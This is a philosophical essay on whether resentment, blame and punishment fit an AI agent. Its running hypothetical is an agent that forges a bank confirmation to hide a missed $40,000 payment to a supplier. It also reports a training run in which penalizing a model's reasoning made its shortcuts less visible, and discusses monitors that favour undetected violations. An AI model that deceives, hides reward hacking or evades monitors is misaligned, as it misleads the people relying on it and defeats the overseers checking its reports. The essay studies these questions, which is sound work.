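Talbert is persuasive about psychopaths, but nobody in that debate doubts that a psychopath makes judgments and acts on them. People disagree about whether an AI agent does. On Talbert's view, the agent wouldn't need to understand morality for resentment to fit, but it would still need a perspective of its own from which the supplier's interests didn't matter.

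### Systems that anticipate objections

The claim that a system without an inner life can't recognize or respond to a demand was easier to accept in 2021 than it is now. An AI agent in 2026 can read an angry email, work out what the sender thinks it owed them, correct the payment and change its procedure so that the problem doesn't recur. It can also predict the complaint and try to prevent it from being made, as the supplier's agent did. In the tests, GPT-6 Astra stopped falsifying data labels when the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do. A system that could respond to a reason would behave this way, but so would one that took the explanation as a hint about what its instructions really meant.

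It therefore seems possible, at least in practical terms, to recognize and answer demands without feeling anything. The first premise also requires the ability to have reactive attitudes, so it matters whether an emotion has to be felt. In *Can machines have emotions?*, Vaidya (2024) rejects the common argument that machines can't have emotions because they lack feelings, but doesn't claim to have shown decisively that they can.

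Resentment without feeling might consist of noticing a slight, holding it against the offender and relenting after an apology. A very simple program can do a crude version of this by playing tit for tat in a repeated game. It cooperates until its opponent cheats, retaliates on the next turn, and cooperates again once the opponent does, but nobody thinks it resents anyone. A more convincing candidate for resentment would at least have to distinguish slights from accidents and accept the same complaints about its own conduct. Current models can do both in conversation, but it isn't clear how far this governs what they do when working alone.

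Antill (2024) argues in *Robots and reactive attitudes* that functionally sophisticated AI systems could be appropriate objects of attitudes like love even if they weren't conscious. It wouldn't follow that resentment fits them, because a being can be worth caring about without being able to answer for what it does. Parents love newborn babies, for example, and Strawson allowed some kinds of love even within the objective attitude.

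Others think consciousness is necessary for much more than emotion. Semler (2025) collects sceptics' reasons for doubting artificial moral agency, including that intention, understanding or moral judgment requires conscious experience. If the sceptics are right about intention, the agent didn't lie to the supplier in the full sense, even though it produced the confirmation because the supplier would believe it. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that we don't know whether advanced AI systems are conscious, and won't know before companies have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed. If he is right, Smith and Vickers can tell the supplier only that if the agent has no inner life, resentment doesn't fit it.

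Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, tries to avoid this uncertainty with conditions that researchers could test. On this account, AI systems can be accountable when they are committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, whether ethical, rational or conventional. A system that almost always tells the truth may be committed to honesty, and so accountable when it lies, but awkwardly, one that lies whenever lying is useful may have no such commitment and so seems to escape accountability. This resembles Watson's problem with Harris, although it is less disturbing in a machine, which users can stop relying on.

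### Whether to treat an agent-like system objectively

Even without settling what the agent is, the supplier has to take some attitude toward it. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that the objective attitude is justified toward the AI systems of the time, including those that seem like agents. Tollon uses David Shoemaker's division of responsibility into three kinds. Attributability concerns character, and the reactions that go with it are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns the quality of someone's judgment, and accountability concerns their regard for others. Tollon thinks that AI systems are exempt from all of them:

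- They have no character for anyone to disdain, because they don't care about anything, and any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them.
- They have no judgment to answer for, because they can provide technical explanations of their outputs but not justifications.
- They can't show poor regard for people, because they can't weigh people's interests or take up anyone's perspective.

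The claim about values fits recommendation software better than a scheming agent. Nobody gave the supplier's agent the aim of deceiving creditors, and the developer had tested for such conduct to prevent it. People also get many of their values from parents and teachers, yet they still have characters of their own. Tollon's stronger point is that the agent doesn't care about anything. If concealing the missed payment was just a step its training made likely in that situation, the lie reveals little about what the agent stands for.

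The claim about justification is now partly out of date. Current language models offer justifications in ordinary moral language, and they can defend or withdraw them when someone objects. It is harder to establish whether a justification had anything to do with the conduct. Tollon discusses a more modest idea from the philosopher Daniel Tigard, "technological answerability", under which a system should be able to recognize requests for answers and respond. For example, a streaming service might tell a user why it suggested a show. Tollon warns that companies could use such answers to satisfy people's psychological needs while hiding real ethical problems. This worry is more serious when an AI agent lies about its reasons.

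Resentment belongs mainly with accountability. Tollon distinguishes anger at a frustrated goal from "agential anger", which seeks retribution against someone for a failure of regard. Only the first kind fits a phone that fails just as its owner is about to buy discounted running shoes. To tell which kind it feels, the supplier could ask whether it would still want the agent to understand what the agent had done if the $40,000 were returned. If so, its anger is agential.

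Whether that anger fits depends on what it takes to weigh someone's interests. An AI agent can list the supplier's interests, predict what will harm them and choose the less damaging option. If regard involves nothing more, Tollon's reason for exempting AI no longer applies to the most capable systems. But Tollon also thinks that someone held to account must be able to appreciate having done wrong, which is why psychopaths don't qualify. A system could predict the harm to the supplier accurately and still lack this appreciation, so the objective attitude remains safer as a provisional judgment about systems we don't understand well. This argument gives less support to Tollon's firmer claim that such systems have no regard to assess.

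There may be a third option besides Strawson's two attitudes. In *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes being disturbed by how legitimate ChatGPT can sound, much as one might be by a con artist. That reaction goes beyond managing a tool, but Williams doesn't treat ChatGPT as a responsible person, because people and machines can't yet reason with each other and revise the norms between them. Williams proposes an attitude that allows some personal involvement and moral appraisal without assigning full responsibility. On this view, the supplier could call the agent deceitful and feel some distaste for it without resenting it.

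### The argument from concealment

The best evidence against the supplier's agent is that it hid what it had done. One can try to get from this to resentment without first deciding whether the agent feels anything:

1. To hide an act from someone, an agent must represent that the person would object to it.
2. An agent that represents an objection and acts to defeat it treats that objection as an obstacle and not as a reason.
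3. Treating people's objections only as obstacles shows disregard for them.
4. Resentment fits conduct that shows disregard.

If the premises are true, resentment fits an agent that conceals its misconduct, leaving aside which copy or version of the agent the supplier would resent. The argument is strong against some excuses, because an agent that covers up a missed payment can't claim it didn't know the payment was missing, and the forgery can't have been an accident.

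But something can hide because it predicts interference, without having anyone's objection in mind. A mouse hides from a cat to avoid being eaten, and a burglar waits until the guard dog is asleep. The agent that hid the missed payment from the supplier could likewise have predicted that complaints would stop it from completing its task, with no idea that the supplier was entitled to complain. Suppose its log reads, "Supplier will contact the manager if it learns the payment failed. Send confirmation first." This shows that the agent expected interference. Now suppose the log reads, "Supplier will rely on this to order materials it can't afford. It would object to being misled. Send confirmation anyway." This looks much more like disregard, but only if the words reflect what produced the forgery.

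A poker program can conceal a great deal without disregard for its opponents. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and the program bets another $100. If exactly a third of such bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls will win $200 one time in three and lose $100 two times in three, so on average calling breaks even and does no better than folding. The program hides its cards and bases its bets on how opponents will respond, but the players have no complaint because they agreed to a game that includes bluffing. If someone secretly put the program into a game whose players had agreed not to bluff, those players would have a complaint, but nothing in the program would correspond to it, and their resentment would fit the person who put it there.

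Suppose someone asks a language model to play a swindler in a detective game. The model invents an alibi, plans how to keep the detective from checking it, and lies when the detective questions it. It does everything the supplier's agent did, and its plan may even mention the detective's objections. But the player asked for this, and can enjoy resenting the swindler without resenting the model.

The supplier's agent could also be described as playing a role, perhaps the embarrassed clerk in one of the many stories it learned from. The forgery would still be harmful, just as an actor who picks a spectator's pocket while playing a thief has really stolen a wallet. But the spectator can resent the actor, who has attitudes that don't belong to the character. With a language model, it is unclear whether there is anything beyond the role to resent. If there isn't, the only candidate for resentment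 is the role itself, and its apparent disregard may last no longer than the conversation. Researchers could look for something more stable by checking whether the agent conceals failures across many unrelated tasks, and whether it continues after being told about the harm.

A human clerk who forged the same confirmation, with the same plan, would deserve resentment on all of these views. The clerk could have treated the supplier's objection as a reason to stop, and would probably resent being deceived in the same way. Watson requires that the clerk be able to understand the supplier's demand, and Smith and Vickers also require that the clerk be capable of resentment. Talbert requires neither, only that the clerk judged that the supplier's loss was no reason against lying. Talbert's view also clearly implies that the victims of a con artist who has never felt guilt can fittingly resent him.

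The four-year-old with chocolate on her face is a counterexample to the argument from concealment as it stands. She knows her father would object and blames the dog to get around that. If concealment were enough, he could fittingly resent her just as he would an adult. Concealment can show that an agent has no excuse, but a child or a machine without an excuse may still be exempt. Talbert could reply that she doesn't yet have the broad ability to weigh reasons that adult psychopaths have. A capable AI agent might have more of that ability than she does, so anyone arguing that resentment fits it would do best to rely on Talbert's account. They would still have to show that the agent has judgments and aims of its own, and a record of concealment is only part of the evidence for that. For now, the supplier has good reason to distrust the agent, and perhaps to call it deceitful, but not enough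 to conclude that resentment is fitting.

### Designing systems that evoke fitting emotions

People will respond emotionally to AI systems whether or not philosophers agree on which responses fit, and developers can influence these responses. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* that developers design artificial entities to evoke emotional reactions that suit the entities' real capacities and moral status. By moral status they mean mattering for one's own sake, as a cat does and a car presumably doesn't. A design can make people "overshoot", by reacting as though a system had more moral status or capacity for welfare than it has, or "undershoot", by reacting as though it had less. A design can also evoke the wrong kind of emotion, for example by making a suffering system appear happy.

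They mention resentment only briefly, when they say it doesn't fit a baby who spills juice on a rug. The example shows that moral status and responsibility should be treated separately, because babies have as much moral status as anyone, but nobody should resent them. So if a designer had somehow established that an AI system could suffer, they would have a reason to make it evoke sympathy, but not yet a reason to make it seem capable of deserving resentment.

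Suppose the supplier confronts the agent, which replies, "I'm so sorry. I panicked and I was ashamed to tell you." If the agent can't panic or feel shame, the apology encourages the supplier to resent the agent and then perhaps forgive it, and neither response would fit. The apology would also be a second deception, though possibly the developer caused it by training the agent to sound contrite. The agent would do better to admit that the confirmation was false, say what the records show and tell the supplier whom to contact at the firm. Schwitzgebel and Sebo make an exception for fiction and role-play, where people can have strong feelings about a character as long as their ordinary attitudes return afterwards. That exception doesn't apply to a supplier asking about a missing payment, who hasn't agreed to take part in a story.

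Designers face a harder choice when experts disagree about what a system is. Schwitzgebel and Sebo want the design to convey the uncertainty, and where possible its source, rather than make everyone confident that the system has some middling status. A system that is probably an agent but probably not sentient would then seem like exactly that. Designers can also correct for known biases, for example by giving a chatbot fewer human features if users tend to read too much humanity into it. It is more controversial to encourage users to feel an emotion that doesn't fit on the grounds that it would do less harm, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy takes no position on whether developers may do this in ordinary circumstances.

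The policy could also be inconvenient for developers. A system that apologizes warmly may keep more customers than one that plainly reports its own forgery, and customers who direct their anger at an apologetic machine may be less angry at the company that sold it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a related case, in which a company trains sentient assistants to say they are happy to work 168 hours a week when they would rather rest. The assistants misrepresent their preferences, but the company chose the falsehood, and users who found out would have good reason to resent the company.

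## What blaming an AI system could achieve

People can have reasons to blame an agent whether or not it deserves blame. Blame can warn others or show support for a victim, and a supplier who has received a forged bank confirmation may want both. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that such benefits give people some reason to blame AI systems.

### The argument from what blame does

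Altehenger and Menges observe that blaming people has several good effects, which they call its valuable functions. They argue that if blame would still have enough of these effects when aimed at a new kind of target, people have some reason to blame that kind of target too. They examine six functions and conclude that blaming an AI system would still serve enough of them. Other considerations can outweigh this reason, so the supplier could have a reason to blame the agent and a better reason not to.

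Their conclusion is about whether blaming an AI system makes sense, which they distinguish from whether the system is blameworthy. They think the argument from functions might justify blaming AI systems even if none ever becomes blameworthy. In a companion paper, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that an AI system's behavior can manifest quality of will, which would make the system blameworthy in the attributability sense. Tollon denies that AI systems are blameworthy in this sense. The argument from functions doesn't depend on the companion paper.

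The argument covers only systems that are agents in a minimal sense, which Altehenger and Menges take from the philosopher Christian List. Such a system has states that represent how things are and states that represent its goals, and it acts on both. The supplier's agent plausibly qualifies. Toddlers and many animals do too, so this kind of agency isn't enough to show that something deserves blame. Altehenger and Menges also define blame broadly, to include shouting at someone, silently resenting them, and calmly removing them from a list of online friends.

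Their main example is a driverless car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. The car doesn't hide its priorities, so anyone who watches it long enough will notice them. But people deceived by an AI agent may never learn there was anything to blame it for, and the agent may react to blame by hiding its conduct better.

### Retribution and changing the system's behavior

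Altehenger and Menges reject retribution as a reason to blame AI systems. They don't think it is good in itself for guilty people to suffer. They also doubt that blame can harm today's AI systems, and retribution requires harm. The supplier may want retribution more after a lie than after a software error, but this doesn't affect either objection.

They are more hopeful that blame could change what a system does. The system would need some way to recognize blame and learn from it, and they describe two. A human supervisor could review the complaints and adjust the system's priorities, or developers could train the system on a large collection of blaming responses so that it could learn from new ones by itself. They see no obstacle in principle. They think AI systems might even be easier to correct than people, because a system that has learned from blame won't relapse through weakness of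 will, and a well-programmed one won't respond to criticism by blaming somebody else.

But a system may learn something other than what its critics intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that shows how. In a small training run that wasn't part of any product, a model was penalized for taking shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

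Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the model's reasoning, fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

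If the 26% rise roughly tracks the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The model needn't have intended to hide anything, because training made it less likely to write certain things down, which was enough to make its shortcuts harder to find. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

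People can blame an AI system only for the lies they discover. Baum (2026) argues more generally, in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, that penalties from an imperfect monitor can favor violations that the monitor misses. Suppose an agent in training gains 10 points for closing a supplier's query with a forgery and loses 50 if someone finds out, which happens one time in ten. The average loss is 5 points, so the agent still comes out ahead by forging. Raising the penalty to 150 makes the average loss 15, which is more than the agent gains. But if the agent becomes good enough at forgery that people catch it only one time in twenty, the average loss drops to 7.5 and the agent comes out ahead again.

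Blame can still help if people blame the system for the forgery but not for admitting it, much as sensible parents go easy on a child who owns up. Explaining a wrong may also help, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's false data labels, although that explanation came before the task, not in response to blame.

The supplier's blame also has to reach something that can learn. An angry message may change how the agent behaves for the rest of the conversation, but it usually won't change the underlying model unless someone at the firm or the developer passes it on. In the first of the two routes that Altehenger and Menges describe, the human supervisor understands the complaint and decides what to do about it. So the supplier could just as well write to the supervisor directly, and a calm report with the forged document attached would probably do more good than an outburst.

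### Moral conversation and the worth of an apology

Blame can also start a conversation about what someone did and why it was wrong, as Michael McKenna and others have emphasized. In Altehenger and Menges's example, a person blames a friend for telling a mean joke about them. The friend learns how the joke came across and can explain herself. Ideally, she apologizes and they make up.

Altehenger and Menges don't think current AI systems can do their part in such a conversation, since even the designers often can't tell why a system made one decision rather than another. In their view, language models also can't explain how they reached their decisions, and may not be able to ask for or receive forgiveness. Researchers may eventually build systems that can explain themselves, perhaps with an "ethical black box" that records decisions the way a flight recorder records flight data.

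Even if researchers never build AI systems that can respond to blame, Altehenger and Menges think blaming them can still start conversations among people. Germans still discuss the wrongs of long-dead Nazis, and Americans those of long-dead slaveholders. The dead can't justify themselves or learn anything, but the discussion helps the living recognize moral reasons and avoid repeating those wrongs. People could discuss a driverless car's conduct in the same way.

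The supplier and the firm could discuss the forged confirmation, and they might disagree about whether a vague message that stalls a creditor is nearly as bad as a forged receipt, or whether software should answer questions about payments at all. But they would first need an accurate account of what happened, and the agent is a poor source for it. A log that the agent writes itself is not an independent record, and Google's accident shows that training can change what goes into it. The bank's records would be a better starting point.

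Suppose the agent admits the forgery and apologizes. Díaz and Blatter's *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions* offers a way to judge what this is worth. Díaz and Blatter point out that emotional expressions serve as requests or demands. Crying is a request for help, shouting is a demand that people back off, and an expression of guilt is a request for forgiveness. They think that whether the emotion is genuine doesn't settle whether people have a reason to comply, because genuineness is neither sufficient nor necessary. A child who throws a tantrum because he can't have candy for dinner is really angry, but his parents still have no reason to give him candy. If a robot frowns just before it attacks the nearest person, everyone nearby should back off, whether or not it is angry.

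They argue that whatever accompanies the expression is what counts. They consider four things that might accompany it: how the system is likely to behave, how it evaluates the situation, what it feels, and what it wants. Their approach suits an apology for deceit well, though they don't work through one.

The supplier cares most about how the agent behaves. People who feel guilty often try to repair the damage and avoid doing the same thing again. If the agent's apologies reliably came with corrected records and honest answers, the supplier would have a practical reason to accept them even if the agent felt nothing. An apology is evidence of future honesty only if the agent is more likely to apologize when it is going to be honest than when it isn't. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent will deceive it again. If the agent apologizes 95% of the time when caught,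 regardless of what it does next, an apology leaves the chance at 30%. If it apologized in 90% of the cases where it went on to behave honestly and 30% of the cases where it didn't, an apology would lower the chance to 12.5%.

Human apologies are often informative because the person apologizing has something to lose. A clerk who admits to forging a confirmation may be fired. An agent that its developer has trained to sound polite and contrite has nothing comparable to lose, so the supplier should give more weight to conduct that a deceiver would avoid. For example, disclosing a second forgery that nobody had noticed would count for more than any number of apologies for the first.

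The agent's evaluation of its conduct could be accurate even if the agent isn't honest. Díaz and Blatter imagine a "morally-trained" Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that expresses anger at a remark. The anger gives the speaker a good reason to reconsider, because Alexa's training reflects how people in general would judge the remark. An agent with similar training might say, correctly, that it had no right to mislead the supplier. This could help someone who wasn't sure whether a wrong had taken place, but the supplier already knows that it had.

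An agent's feelings and desires could give people moral reasons to respond to it. If the agent suffered until someone forgave it, that would be a reason to forgive it. Díaz and Blatter think it is indeterminate whether AI systems are conscious, but say that even some likelihood of feeling may justify a precautionary response. They find it easier to accept that some AI systems have motives, since a system that learns by reinforcement already works toward goals. On some moral theories, frustrating those goals could matter if they resembled basic needs like companionship, though Díaz and Blatter know of no AI system with such goals. These considerations could make it kind to forgive the agent, without making its next confirmation any more reliable.

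Díaz and Blatter add that an intention to manipulate can count against responding. This matters here because the agent has already sent the supplier a message designed to prevent a complaint. If it apologizes to keep the supplier from calling the firm's manager, the apology continues the deception, even if every word is true.

### Protest and signaling

Angela Smith treats blame as a kind of moral protest. The person blaming protests that the victim didn't deserve such treatment, and seeks recognition of this from the wrongdoer or other people. Talbert says protest is largely for the protester and fellow victims, so it can make sense even if it never changes the wrongdoer's mind. Altehenger and Menges point out that people protest against cruel dictators who will never hear about it. They consider protest a clear example of a function blame can still serve when its target is an AI system,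 since pedestrians can stand up for their own safety whether or not the driverless car understands them.

Protest may be more useful against a deceiver than against a reckless car. The forged confirmation led the supplier to order materials it couldn't pay for, which made it look careless. If the supplier says publicly that the agent deceived it, its creditors learn that it had good grounds for expecting the money. Most of this benefit comes from publishing the facts, though. By protesting, the supplier also asserts that it was entitled to the truth.

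Critics may reply that such protests are really aimed at the makers. When pedestrians say that a car's priorities are unacceptable, they want someone to change them, and only the manufacturer or a regulator can. If the manufacturer corrected the software, apologized and compensated the pedestrians the car had endangered, they probably wouldn't feel that the car still owed them something. If a taxi company apologized and compensated them after one of its drivers had knowingly endangered them, they might well want to hear from the driver too.

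The reply is less convincing in the supplier case. It would be unfair to accuse the firm or the developer of forgery. The supplier can still object that it unknowingly dealt with unsupervised software, and the firm may owe the supplier something even if nobody there is to blame. But only a protest against the agent would be about the lie itself, so this case supports Altehenger and Menges better than their own example does.

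Talbert's account supports them only up to a point, because he thinks resentment still requires a wrongdoer who judged that the victim's interests didn't matter. If the agent makes no such judgments, the supplier still has an audience for the protest, but the agent has shown no contempt for the supplier to protest against.

David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas see blame as a signal. Someone who angrily objects to a colleague's racist joke shows everyone present that they care about the norm against racism and will help to enforce it. The victim also learns that they have an ally. Shoemaker and Vargas note that people rarely blame wrongdoers face to face and do it far more often behind their backs, so the signal doesn't have to reach the person at fault. The signal is informative because blame is often nearly automatic and so hard to fake. Altehenger and Menges conclude that blaming AI systems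 can send the same signal. They expect this to become more important as machines take over jobs like waiting tables, where a robot that served white customers first would leave other customers in need of reassurance.

The value of such a signal depends on who sends it and what they risk or give up by sending it. An employee who rebukes a colleague for lying to a supplier risks a quarrel and perhaps a friendship, but nobody runs that risk by rebuking software. If the firm's manager writes that everyone is appalled by what the agent did, the manager gives up nothing and draws attention away from the decision to let the agent work alone. The supplier would learn more about the firm's values if the firm offered to pay part of the $40,000, or had a person check every payment from then on.

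Blame from people without a stake in the dispute is more informative, and so is its absence. A business partner who laughs off the forgery because "it's only software" may be showing how he would feel about using such software to delay paying his own creditors.

### Relationships with a system that lies

In T. M. Scanlon's account, blaming someone roughly means recognizing that they have impaired a relationship and changing one's own attitudes and expectations accordingly. The relationship need not be close, and Scanlon extends the idea to companies. If a ferry company's negligence leads to a fatal accident, for example, the public can suspend its trust by having the company's license revoked. An entity can be a party to such a relationship if it can make decisions and conform to the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident.

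Altehenger and Menges think many AI systems meet this condition. They imagine replacing Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, with an AI system that is supposed to prioritize the household's staff plan. After working well for a long time, it starts to neglect the plan and search the internet for deals instead. Its users stop relying on it and order a new one, much as Stevens's employer might give the staff plan to somebody else. Altehenger and Menges also draw comparisons with pets, and with donors who give less to a charity after one of its activists injures bystanders.

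This function applies easily to a deceiver. The supplier can refuse to take the agent's word, ask the bank directly for records and insist on dealing with a person. The forged confirmation also gives it reason to doubt every confirmation the agent sent before, so it has more to reconsider than the users of the artificial butler, who learn from a neglected staff plan that the system has begun to fail.

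It is less clear that the supplier and the agent ever had the relationship the supplier thought they had. An agent that tells the truth only when it expects someone to check conforms to a standard, and not by accident, but that standard is closer to "don't get caught" than to "don't lie". A con artist's victims are similarly mistaken about their relationship with him, but he at least could have kept the standard they thought he accepted.

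The supplier should also be wary of any other firm that uses the same model, even though it has never received a message from that firm's copy. This distrust of every copy is more like the reaction to a product recall than to a betrayal, since nobody would distrust a dishonest clerk's identical twin for what the clerk did.

This may not really be a function of blame. A driver who runs out of fuel because of a faulty gauge will stop trusting the gauge and replace it, without blaming it. Altehenger and Menges could answer that a gauge doesn't make decisions, while an AI system acts on priorities that its users can reasonably expect it to keep. That difference is real, but someone who takes the objective attitude can also recognize it and take the same precautions. The supplier would have to change how it deals with the agent even if it were certain that the agent couldn't be blameworthy.

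### Whether blaming the system protects the people behind it

The most practical objection is that blaming an AI system could help the people who are at fault. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that companies can dodge responsibility more easily when people treat AI as a moral agent and forget who built it and why. Systems that explain themselves could make this worse because, according to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), people may see such systems as responsible for their decisions, which could obscure the responsibility of the humans involved. If so, the explainable systems that would make moral conversation with AI possible would also make it easier for those humans to avoid blame.

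Altehenger and Menges accept that the worry is legitimate and give three replies. First, they claim only that there is some reason to blame AI systems, which the risk of shielding a culprit may outweigh. Second, sometimes there is no culprit to shield, as in the cases philosophers call responsibility gaps. Third, blaming the system is sometimes worthwhile despite this risk, for example when a victim needs support immediately and the person at fault isn't there.

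The supplier case seems to fit the second reply, because the developer and the firm had both taken reasonable care. But the supplier doesn't know this when it discovers the forgery. Finding out would take an investigation, which may never happen if everyone is content to blame the agent. The reply therefore works best once somebody has checked what the humans did, and by then some of the benefits of an immediate response are gone.

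The third reply works only if there is no better way to support the victim. But a colleague can tell the supplier's manager that anyone would have trusted that confirmation, which offers the same solidarity without accusing anyone.

On the other hand, people can blame one party without blaming another any less. The pensioners who lost their deposits to the con artist can blame both him and a newspaper that ran his advertisement after readers had complained. Whether people blame companies less when they can blame the AI system is an empirical question, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines part of it with mock jurors. The shielding objection needs such evidence because it concerns the effects of blame, not whether AI systems deserve it.

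### Whether useful blame can still be a mistake

Altehenger and Menges rely heavily on a comparison between blaming AI systems and blaming the dead, which supports less than they need. A dead slaveholder can't hear a protest, but he could have understood one when he was alive, and he was responsible for what he did. The comparison shows that blame doesn't need a listener, but not that it can do without someone who was responsible in the first place. If blame is a form of address, as Watson suggests, then blaming the dead means addressing people who can no longer hear it, while blaming an AI system may mean addressing something that never understood moral demands.

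They also have an argument that doesn't depend on the dead. People usually think undeserved blame is wrong because it hurts the one blamed, which is unfair. If blame can't hurt an AI system, this objection no longer applies, and the benefits of blaming it might be enough to justify doing so.

This leaves out another problem with undeserved blame. It can misrepresent its target as well as hurt them, and it can misrepresent them without hurting anyone. Suppose that after the four-year-old who said the dog ate the cake has gone to bed, her father tells a friend on the phone that she is a wicked liar and that he resents her for it. She never finds out, and it doesn't affect how he treats her. The friend may even come away thinking that the father values honesty highly, but the father is still wrong about his daughter.

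Altehenger and Menges call blame fully appropriate only if it is fitting, deserved and permissible. They allow that it may sometimes be permissible to blame children who aren't fully blameworthy, because of the good it does. So if AI systems aren't blameworthy, the argument shows at most that blaming them can be useful and permissible. The optimists Strawson discusses had a similar difficulty when they defended blame by its influence on behavior.

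It is also hard to blame an agent just to gain the benefits of blame. A supplier who has concluded that the agent isn't blameworthy can't simply decide to resent it. The supplier could pretend to, but would lose some of the benefits. Shoemaker and Vargas think blame is informative because it is hard to fake, so observers would learn less from pretended resentment, and anyone who saw through it might wonder what else the supplier was pretending about.

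Protest and the withdrawal of trust don't have this problem, because neither requires anger. The supplier can state that it was owed the truth and that the confirmation was forged, and it can refuse to take the agent's word again. All of this is blame under Altehenger and Menges's broad definition, though Strawson might well have called it the objective attitude.

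## Whether an AI system can be punished

A person can blame someone silently, or long after the wrongdoer has died, but punishment requires doing something to someone. To punish the supplier's agent for forging a bank confirmation, a court would need a sanction that left the agent worse off. Developers already retrain, shut down and delete AI systems that misbehave. Whether these measures could be punishment depends on what punishment is and on what in an AI system could be punished.

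### What counts as punishment

Most of the debate starts from a definition by H. L. A. Hart, which Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, treats as the classical one. According to Hart, the standard case of punishment has five elements:

1. It involves pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant.
2. It is for an offence against legal rules.
3. It is of an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
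4. Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
5. The authority that imposes and administers it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offence broke.

Under this definition, a hospital that locks up a dangerous patient isn't punishing the patient, because there has been no offence. If the pensioners slashed the con artist's tyres, that wouldn't be punishment either, because they have no legal authority.

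Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment also expresses condemnation of the offender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment*, this condemnation separates punishments from taxes and mere penalties. A city might charge one factory for every tonne of waste it sends to landfill, and fine another the same amount for dumping waste in a river. The city takes the same sum from both, but condemns only the second for doing wrong.

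Thomsen questions each part of Hart's definition of punishment, and finds it strange that the punisher has to be human, since intelligent aliens could presumably punish people too. This matters for AI because a monitoring program might suspend a lying agent automatically. Under Hart's fourth element, which requires a human punisher, the suspension would not be punishment. It might not be punishment even if the definition left out the word "human", unless the monitoring program can intend what it does and condemn the agent for lying.

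Treatment that lacks one element of Hart's definition may still be punishment, because he was defining only the standard case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* notes that he also recognized "sub-standard or secondary" cases, such as punishing people whom nobody believes to be offenders. He warned against using a definition to end a moral argument, so even if nothing people do to an AI system counts as punishment, they can still ask whether a court should do something very similar.

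### Retraining, deletion, withdrawal and loss of assets

Suppose a future statute lets a court convict the supplier's AI agent of fraud. The conviction would establish an offence, the court would have authority to punish it, and the judge could condemn what the agent did. It would still be doubtful whether the sentence was unpleasant for the agent, and whether the sentence fell on the offender at all.

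Retraining adjusts a system so that it is less likely to forge documents. A developer would use the same procedure on an agent that kept misreading dates. The closest human equivalent is compulsory treatment, which many people would dread. But the agent may not dread a change in its dispositions, and once retraining has succeeded, it has no old habits left to miss.

Although deletion looks like execution, companies also delete models because newer ones are cheaper to run, and nobody thinks those models have been executed. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) suggest in *Till I can get my satisfaction* that destroying a driverless car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of some software does, and that the public may not see deletion as harmful.

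Withdrawing a system from use resembles prison or the loss of a license, but it may not be unpleasant for a machine. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes a drone that engineers were training to stay inside a circle and fly toward its center. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned that when it was far from the center, the quickest way back was to fly out of the circle and be switched off. Whether a shutdown is a setback for a machine depends on the machine's objective.

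The firm would pay any fine imposed on the agent, because the agent handles the firm's money but owns none. Legislators could allow AI systems to own property, as corporations can, but losing $5,000 would matter to an agent only if it wanted the money for something.

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) defends the idea that AI systems can be punished. Hart's definition requires only consequences that are "normally considered unpleasant", so prison was still punishment for the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, even though he wanted to go there. The paper suggests that this is because a punishment can set back someone's interests even if the person doesn't mind it. Some philosophers, including Philippa Foot, think that things can be good or bad for a plant because of how it normally lives and grows. Perhaps deletion is bad for an AI system in the same way, because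 it stops the system from functioning. Feinberg disagreed about plants, because he thought that having interests requires desires and aims, which in turn require something like belief.

Foot's sense of "bad for" seems too weak here. Blunting a lawnmower's blades stops it from performing its function well, but nobody can punish a lawnmower. Abbott and Sarch present the argument only as a possibility, and think another reply may be stronger. They separate conviction from punishment, and suggest that a court could convict an AI system and condemn its conduct even if no sentence could hurt it. Such a conviction would satisfy Feinberg's condition but not Hart's first.

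A negative training signal is further from punishment than any of these sanctions. Psychologists who study conditioning use "punishment" for a consequence that makes a behavior less frequent, and Ungless and colleagues distinguish this use from legal punishment. When developers train a model by reinforcement, they score its outputs and adjust the model to make low-scoring outputs less likely. A lie may get a low score, but so may a clumsy sentence or a wrong sum. A low score doesn't presuppose an offence or an offender, and it isn't an expression of condemnation. Developers usually don't include the score in the model's input. They use it to calculate changes to the model, much as they would adjust a spam filter to correct its errors.

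A training signal could be part of a punishment if a court ordered it in response to an offence, just as a court can order an offender to attend a course. But it would be punishment mostly because of the court order, and the signal would still have to be unpleasant for the model.

### Whether punishment requires suffering

Sparrow accepts that an advanced military robot might have goals of its own, which people could frustrate by restricting or destroying it. He doesn't think this would be enough for punishment. According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, he argues that the robot would have to suffer in a way we found morally compelling. If we learned that we had punished an innocent robot, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it.

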